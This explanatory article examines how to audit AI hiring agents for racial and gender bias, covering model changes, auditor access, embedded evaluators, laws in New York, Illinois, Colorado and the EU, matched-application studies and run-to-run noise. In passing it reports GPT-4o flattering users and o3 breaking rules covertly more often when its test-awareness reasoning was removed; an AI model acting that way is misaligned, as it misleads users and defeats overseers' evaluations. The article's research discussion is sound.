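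Such a change can also be brief. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within a week. Its tests before the release had generally looked good.

Even a dated model name does not guarantee that the system will behave the same way throughout an audit. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made the answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse, although the company had not replaced the models. At the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because its routine evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting.

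These episodes involved accuracy and tone, so they don't show how far a racial gap in shortlisting would move, but they are reason enough to retest. An auditor could give the firm a fixed set of several hundred applications to rerun every week, then compare the results with those from the day of the audit, allowing for variation between identical runs.

Retirement of the underlying model causes a different problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and closed developers' access to it that July. A twelve-month audit certificate for an agent built on that model would have remained valid for more than half a year after the agent lost access to it. A rejected applicant who sued later would have needed OpenAI's help to have the decision rerun, whereas an employer with a scoring model only needs to have kept the file. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its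 publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes a later rerun possible in principle, if the company agrees to it and the employer has kept the prompt, the notes and the web pages.

### Levels of access

How much of the specification an auditor can check depends on the access they have.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the supplier's model | Testing the model on invented applications | The employer's prompt, tools and notes |
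| Queries to the employer's agent | Testing the system that makes the decisions | How it has treated real applicants |
| Logs | Comparing real decisions and reading what the agent looked up | What it would have done with a different applicant |
| Weights | Keeping a fixed copy, measuring internal activity, training the model further | Where a behaviour came from |
| Training data | Searching for likely sources of a bias | Proof that they caused it, which would require retraining |

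An outsider can learn a lot about a fixed scoring model from queries alone, because the model they query is the one that makes the decisions. Most outsiders who test a language model can query only the supplier's model, which may behave differently inside an employer's software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She said that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She added that testing a complete agent is still expensive and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

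Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes what evaluators gain from deeper access to a model. The paper is about deception, but its methods would also be useful to bias auditors. Raw chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, may contain reasons that the final answer omits. Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further. Access to activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, lets them look for signs of something that never appears in the model's text.

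When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages in which it speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment required more access than an ordinary customer account provides. A bias auditor could use the same method to find out whether an agent treats applicants more evenly when its reasoning mentions an audit.

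Training data is less useful for auditing an agent than for auditing a score. An auditor could swap the health-care score's label, but a general-purpose language model has no such label, and retraining the model from scratch would cost far more than any bias audit.

The parts also belong to different companies. The supplier has the weights and the training data, while the employer has the prompt, the notes, the logs and perhaps some record of how the new staff performed. An auditor with full access to only one company would still be missing part of the specification.

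### Outside assessors at the AI companies

From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The assessment covered the risk from AI agents that the companies themselves were using.

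Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic also decides which passages fall into those categories.

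On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR discloses at the start that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

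A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version of a redacted METR report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

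OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms vary by assessor.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of access terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved, decides on requests for further access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. However, it takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give the complete findings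 to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its work as essential. One limit is that Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

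ProPublica's readers could check its COMPAS analysis against the published data. Outsiders who suspected a mistake in METR's November report would often have nothing to check it against. Although the embedded assessors have far more access to a model than any earlier auditor had, their readers may get less of the evidence than earlier auditors' readers did.

OpenAI's agenda for its assessors also leaves out discrimination. Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls, METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings. A bias audit could follow the same arrangements, but it would still cover only the supplier's half of the specification. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures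 and controls around a model as on the model itself. In hiring, most of those procedures belong to the employer.

### What the law requires

Mullainathan said the advantage of algorithms depends on "proper regulation". New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within one year of its use and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The audit uses the impact ratio to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

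The law works fairly well for a fixed score but badly for an agent. An employer could pass the audit in January, rewrite the agent's prompt in February and rely on the January figures until the end of the year. The published summary must give the date the employer began using the tool, but need not identify the model version or prompt. The city's rules also let an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit based on other employers' data. This is reasonable for a vendor's fixed formula, which is the same everywhere, but two employers who rent the same language model and write their own prompts may have quite different systems.

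Compliance with the law has been hard to measure. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, and employers with worse results may have had an incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

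In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm performs bias audits under the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Enforcement depends partly on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

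Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Because the ban applies to each use, an employer cannot avoid it by rewording a prompt, but the amendments do not require employers to test anything.

Colorado planned something closer to a continuing audit. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Of the American laws described here, it was the only one that required a new assessment when a system changed. The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January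 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the remaining duties, mainly transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, which the state's attorney general can enforce with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists human review. The law will therefore not produce audits itself, but the records it requires could help someone else conduct one if they include the prompt and the model version.

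The European Union's AI Act treats the two parts of an agent separately. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The employer must keep the logs for at least six months. The provider of a hiring system can carry out the required assessment without an outside auditor. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

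This law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned for the change and documented it in the original assessment. An employer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider, with all the provider's duties. A personnel department might do this without realising by writing a screening prompt for an ordinary chatbot. It is uncertain how the rule on substantial modifications applies to small changes. A new model version would probably count, while a reworded prompt or another month of notes might not, even if it changed who got shortlisted.

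Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Suppliers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for systemic risks. The accompanying Code of Practice calls for rigorous testing, and Apollo Research notes that adequate access for a company's own evaluators under the Code includes chains of thought and, where appropriate, activations. The Code specifically names the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A supplier could meet these requirements without testing how its model ranks job applicants.

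Lawsuits are another way to get evidence. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday can be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of acting on their behalf. In May 2025, she let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday said in its filings that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. In the May ruling, the judge decided who could be invited to join the case, but not whether the software discriminates.

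The case against Workday does not depend on an annual certificate or a registered version, so unlike New York's law, it does not assume a fixed tool. But the plaintiffs still have to specify which system they are suing over, and the parties have already disputed this. Workday objected to including people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product it acquired in 2024, after the suit began. Workday said HiredScore was separate technology. In July 2025, the judge included them and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on HiredScore's AI features.

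## Testing decisions with matched applications

Once auditors know which system to test and can send it queries, they usually run a matched-application test. They submit applications that are identical except for a signal of race or gender, then compare the decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers in a similar way. Since 2023, researchers have run many such tests on language models and have reached different conclusions about which groups the models favour.

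### From employers to language models

The auditor starts with a job description and a base profile, such as a résumé without a name. The names usually come from lists that researchers have tested in surveys, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, to see which group people associate with each name. The auditor puts each name on the same profile and sends each version to the model in a separate request, so the model has no record of the others. The model returns a rating or a yes-or-no decision. If the auditor puts several applications in one request, the model can also rank them. The difference between the groups' average results is the estimated effect of the names.

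Matched applications are easier to test on a model than on an employer. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, paired 1,920 Belgian job vacancies with 18 fictitious candidates each and had GPT-3.5 rate all 34,560 combinations, which took about eight hours. An employer who received two identical CVs might notice, so field researchers have to vary them. GPT-3.5 kept nothing between calls, so Lippens could send CVs that differed only in the name.

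In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. One application in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other had a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5 usually gave both applicants in a pair the same answer, but it accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443.

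Gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If the names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a division this uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance. Gao and colleagues compare the result with a field experiment published in 2022, in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

### What a name can isolate

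Since the profiles are otherwise identical, only the names can explain a systematic gap, but it is less clear that race does. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) argue in *What's in a Name?* that such a test measures the effect of names, which correlate with race but also with other things, such as social class. They say a gap may help to prove disparate impact but is not direct evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for intentionally treating people differently because of race or sex.

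A particular name can affect scores more than the ethnic group it signals. On Lippens's scale of 1 to 100, the average penalties for different ethnic groups were between 1.0 and 2.4 points. But two names used for Central African men differed by about 7 points, with Gaetan Bihsinga averaging 62.6 and Tanguy Mangala 69.7. Some of this gap is probably chance, since each name appeared on relatively few CVs. Still, an auditor who uses only a few names per group may partly be measuring the effect of those names rather than the effect of the group.

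Conversely, a model may not associate a name with the intended group at all, in which case finding no bias is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

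A name test also misses any bias that comes from something other than names. A system that receives no names passes automatically, just as the health-care score would have passed a what-if test for race because race was not one of its inputs. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from real applications for teaching jobs, and the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. They also trained a simple statistical model that predicted race and gender fairly accurately from what remained.

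*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) found large gaps under these conditions. The researchers gave nine language models about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. For eight of the nine, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group was below the 0.8 warning level. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a hiring model that did much better in the same comparison. Impact ratios alone don't prove that the language models were biased, but all nine would have passed a name test because they never saw the names.

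### Conflicting results from 2023 to 2025

Two early studies found that models favoured women and minorities. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions on matters such as loans, visas and organ transplants. They varied each question across every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, making 9,450 versions, and recorded the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 would answer yes. The model was more likely to approve women, non-binary people and people of other races than a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to approve older people. The advantages were much smaller when names replaced explicit statements of race and gender, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

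Gaebler and colleagues took the applications of 801 people who had sought teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They then asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat above white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause may be post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct biases.

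Other researchers used much the same method and found penalties for some groups. In Lippens's study, GPT-3.5 gave candidates with Dutch names the highest scores. White American names scored a point lower than Dutch ones, which suggests that part of the gap came from the Dutch-language prompt. But Black American names scored 0.9 points below white American ones, and the language of the prompt is unlikely to explain that. Men's and women's scores did not differ on average. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also audited GPT-3.5's ratings of résumés and found bias against women and minorities.

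Salinas and colleagues asked language models for numbers instead of hiring decisions. They wrote 42 prompts, such as how much to offer someone for a used bicycle or what starting salary to offer a lawyer, and ran each one 100 times with each of 40 names. Their main model was GPT-4, and five others showed similar patterns. Names associated with Black people and women generally led to worse outcomes, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. In most scenarios the gap disappeared when the prompt included a relevant figure, such as the bicycle's list price or the applicant's previous salary. Adding a figure may work less well in practice, because the test gave every name the same previous salary, while real salaries may already reflect discrimination.

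Some studies found bias in both directions. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the study of about 361,000 résumés by An and colleagues, which Kim and Eisler cite, found that five models favoured women but penalised Black men. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women when choosing from a set of candidates but gave them lower salaries than equally qualified men when setting pay one person at a time.

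Suppliers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about the models an employer would rent today. The disagreement is still a problem for auditors, because anyone who had used just one of these designs would have reported a clear answer.

The age of the models explains part of it. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with the same design. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favoured white and male names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. But this trend depends on a single early model. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured women and minorities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two résumé audits of the same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. *Who Gets the Callback?*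 (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports that most of the mid-sized open models tested on 332,044 job advertisements favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

The results also depend on which question the auditor asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked a set of older models three questions about the same 120 résumés, in separate calls. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men and rated the women as better qualified, but most of the models recommended lower pay for women. Averaged across industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. An audit of hiring decisions alone would have found an advantage for women and missed the lower pay.

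### The same appeals in several formats

The earlier studies used different models, names, tasks and materials, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied the format within a single study. The test uses requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on 1.3 million campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Lukk wrote 15 scenarios by hand, each with five versions of how the need arose. In one rent scenario, the person was laid off in one version and fired for missing shifts because of drinking in another. Combining these with four racial groups and two genders gives 600 appeals.

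Fourteen models from seven suppliers rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals together, and divided $10,000 among several people.

Each task with more than one appeal came in two forms. In the transparent form, the same appeal appeared several times in one prompt under names from different groups. In the disguised form, each name came with a different scenario, so nothing in the prompt made it look like a test. A single disguised prompt can't be used to detect bias, because one person's scenario may be more urgent than another's. Lukk therefore rotated the names so that, over many prompts, each group appeared equally often with each scenario.

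When the models rated appeals singly, they slightly favoured minority claimants. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked appeals, the gap clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 places behind white claimants (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, but that estimate was also compatible with no gap, and there was no detectable difference between Black and white claimants.

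How the models divided money depended much more on whether the prompts were transparent or disguised. In transparent prompts that varied race or gender, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the prompts that varied race. In disguised prompts, equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

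Four claimants shared $10,000, so a gap of $121 is about 5% of an average share. The reason for the need had a much bigger effect. People whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had caused it themselves, and people who had sought treatment for a problem such as alcoholism received $795 more than those who had not.

The jump from $36 to $121 may overstate how much bias the transparent form hides. Both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so gaps that arise by chance add up instead of cancelling out. These chance gaps are close to zero when a model splits the money equally, but they can be substantial when the amounts vary with every story. An auditor could estimate their size by dividing names from one racial group into two arbitrary sets and measuring the gap between them.

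### A larger test in hiring, lending and triage

Two months after Lukk's study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. It combined each of 12 nameless profiles per field with the 40 names Lukk had used. Five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

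Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the difference between Black and white job applicants changed direction between ratings and rankings. They found no sign that it did. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). Even if no real effects existed, 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms, so they applied a stricter threshold, which none of the comparisons met.

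A study can also find nothing because it is too small or too crude. Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this in three ways.

First, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The method therefore works for the larger disparities, but not for ones as small as those in dispute.

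Second, they ran equivalence tests, which show whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. In hiring, they narrowly ruled out a rating gap as large as the 0.09 points Lukk found for Black claimants. The first set of hiring rankings was too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.067 places, Lukk's largest, so they collected 600 more groups of four. The combined data ruled out any gap above 0.052 places. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. The lending and triage rankings remained too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.067 places.

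Third, they ran Lukk's own appeals through their five models. Their two estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Listing an application first raised it by an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The difference between the two effects is uncertain, so position mattered about as much as race or gender, and perhaps more.

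One of their side experiments shows how easily a matched test can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. This happened because the schedule that assigned names to applications had accidentally given Black names to weaker candidates. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

### Weighing the two studies

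The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The table gives the estimates for each format, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison with white names | Lukk, aid appeals | Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, Black names | 0.09 points higher (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.047 points higher (0.002 to 0.092) |
| Ranking, Black names | No detectable difference | 0.008 places apart (−0.044 to 0.060) |
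| Ranking, Asian names | 0.067 places lower (0.017 to 0.116) | No detectable difference |
| Yes-or-no decision, Black names | Not tested | 0.2 percentage points lower (−0.5 to 0.2) |

Both found a small advantage for Black names in single ratings and no detectable advantage in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran's rating gap did not pass their stricter threshold, but a weak preference may well be real, because a similar gap appeared in lending and four of the five models rated Black names higher in hiring.

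The two studies disagree mainly about the ranking penalty, and the newer one does not fully settle the question. Lukk's clearest penalty was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran used the size of that penalty as their benchmark, but they could rule it out only between Black and white applicants, where Lukk had also found no ranking gap. Their estimate for Asian applicants in hiring is too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's. They also let models give equal ranks, and they point out that part of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to put applications in strict order.

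Vohra and Ravikiran's newer study is more convincing than Lukk's about what ties mean. Lukk noted that models split the money equally when only race or gender varied, but almost never when the cause of the need varied, and took this as a sign that the behaviour was specific to protected traits. But the cause of someone's need is a plausible reason to give more or less money. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models ranked these equally every time, just as they did when only race differed. Equal treatment in a transparent test may therefore just be a sensible response to otherwise identical applications, although the models also usually described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests when asked what they were for. Either way, a test that always ends in a tie cannot show how a model would rank applicants who differ in other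 ways, as real ones do.

Neither study found the strong racial preferences that some earlier audits reported. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran's interval rules out a penalty for Black applicants larger than about half a percentage point, well below the 3.2 points that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers two decades earlier. But this result comes from 12 synthetic profiles, five models and a very short prompt, and only the names signalled race.

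Auditors can test software in ways that aren't practical with real hiring managers. Vohra and Ravikiran could repeat the test with several formats, plant biases and collect more data when an estimate was too imprecise. They needed all of this because the answer could depend on the format. An auditor of a fixed scoring model doesn't have that problem, since the model has only one format.

### What one format can certify

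The format of a test can hide a difference between applications as well as create one. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested six formats on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job in India. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version. A change of name may likewise lower a score without changing a yes-or-no answer. A yes-or-no audit would then miss a bias that could affect the outcome if an employer used the scores to pick the top ten.

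Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of caste-associated surnames, but strong effects of résumé order. All four of their models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When the weaker résumé came second, two of the models chose it more often than the stronger one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the application listed first had the advantage, so an auditor cannot assume which position is favored and adjust for it.

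Researchers usually rotate the order of the applications so that position doesn't favour any group. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a name, but it hides the bias that can arise when a firm's software sorts applications by surname. To detect that bias, the auditor has to keep the firm's own ordering in at least one version of the test.

Suppose an auditor changes the names on single applications and detects no effect on an agent's ratings. This shows that any effect is too small for the test to detect, for that version of the system and those profiles and names. The result does not cover how the agent chooses ten people from 200, because comparing applicants is a different task. To certify the shortlisting, the auditor would have to submit whole piles of realistic, varied applications, rotate the names among them over many runs, and deliberately introduce a disparity to find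 out how small a bias the test could detect.

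## Separating bias from random variation

If a fixed scoring model returns a different score after an auditor changes the name on an application, the name caused the difference. But an agent may change its answer even when the application stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a medical agent the identical record of a patient with signs of heart damage twice. The agent recommended intensive care in only one of the two runs. If the researchers had changed the patient's race between the runs, the result would have looked like discrimination.

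### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of this variation is deliberate, and the temperature setting controls how much. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable word fragment, so in theory an auditor could use that setting to make an agent's results as repeatable as a fixed model's scores.

Setting a model's temperature to zero often fails to make its answers repeatable on a shared server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 word fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

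The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit is enough to change the output when two options are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on the probabilities themselves was negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a problem for auditors, because a small bias is also most likely to change a decision when the model is undecided.

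Auditors can sometimes fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this makes the sampling repeatable but does not address variation from batching. Some services don't accept a seed, including the one Young and Matthews used to access Claude Haiku 4.5 for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They tested 22 other model configurations with a seed, and in 11 of them, using the same seed for both patients did not make the comparison steadier. Auditors can't always control temperature either. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers' models.

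Suppliers could solve the batch problem. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the server's calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the new version took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26.

Even where setting the temperature to zero removes random variation, it is the wrong setting for auditing an agent that runs at 0.7. Suppose an agent running at 0.7 shortlists an applicant 90% of the time under one name and 60% of the time under another. At temperature zero it might shortlist the applicant every time under both names, and the audit would miss a large bias. If the rates at 0.7 were 51% and 49%, the agent at temperature zero might always shortlist the applicant under one name and never under the other, so the audit would find that the name decided the outcome.

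### Measuring the noise floor

Alternatively, the auditor can accept the variation and measure it by submitting the same input several times and recording how much the answers differ. The auditor then has to judge any difference between groups against this variation, called the noise floor.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each through an agent that made six yes-or-no decisions about every patient, such as whether to admit them or prescribe an opioid. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the 96 combinations of case and decision gave 4,320 comparisons. The two answers differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Most of the disagreement came from a few contested decisions, and the agent gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of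 the 96 combinations.

The researchers repeated the test on five other models and found floors from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or supplier. An auditor therefore can't use one system's floor to audit another. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the disagreement for three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer. For a model on a commercial server, repeated answers still differed 2.3% of the time.

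A firm could make its agent steadier by running it five times and taking the majority decision. This lowered the main agent's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. But the firm would then have to use the five-run version for real decisions, since that is what the auditor tested.

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the name changes. Comparing the flip rate with the noise floor seems natural, but it is a poor way to look for small biases. If *p* is the chance of approval under one name and *q* the chance under the other, then:

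Expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

Suppose the chances of a favorable decision are 50% under one name and 60% under the other. Two identical runs disagree 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time under the first name and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% under the second, so the noise floor is the average, 49%. The expected flip rate between names is 50%. A ten-point advantage, which would be very large in hiring, therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the noise floor. An audit could easily find a flip rate no higher than the noise floor and wrongly conclude that the agent was fair.

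The direction of the flips is much more informative. Of every 100 pairs in this example, 30 would favour the second name and 20 the first. Without bias, the flips would split evenly. Gao and colleagues used this comparison in their test of GPT-3.5. It works even with one run per name if there are many profiles, but biases in opposite directions on different profiles can cancel out.

No auditor can measure a hiring manager's noise floor in this way, because the manager would recognise the repeated résumé.

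### Why more groups look like more bias

Audits of several groups at once are open to a different mistake, which Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found in an early draft of their own paper, *AgentFairBench*. Their benchmark tests hiring, lending and medical triage decisions by submitting each profile under six names, one for each combination of white, Black or Hispanic with male or female. To measure how much the names mattered, the team took the range of the six scores, which is the highest minus the lowest. In the draft, they compared the average range with the average difference between two identical runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

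Nearly all of it was an artefact. Suppose a model ignores names completely, and its scores for a given applicant vary from run to run along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Statisticians have long known how far apart such scores fall on average:

Average difference between two runs = 1.128 × 5 = 5.6 points

Average range of six runs = 2.534 × 5 = 12.7 points

Testing six names takes six runs, and the range of their scores averages 12.7 points even though the names have no effect. That is 2.25 times the average range for two runs. Six runs are more likely than two to include an unusually high or low score, and adding a score can never narrow the range.

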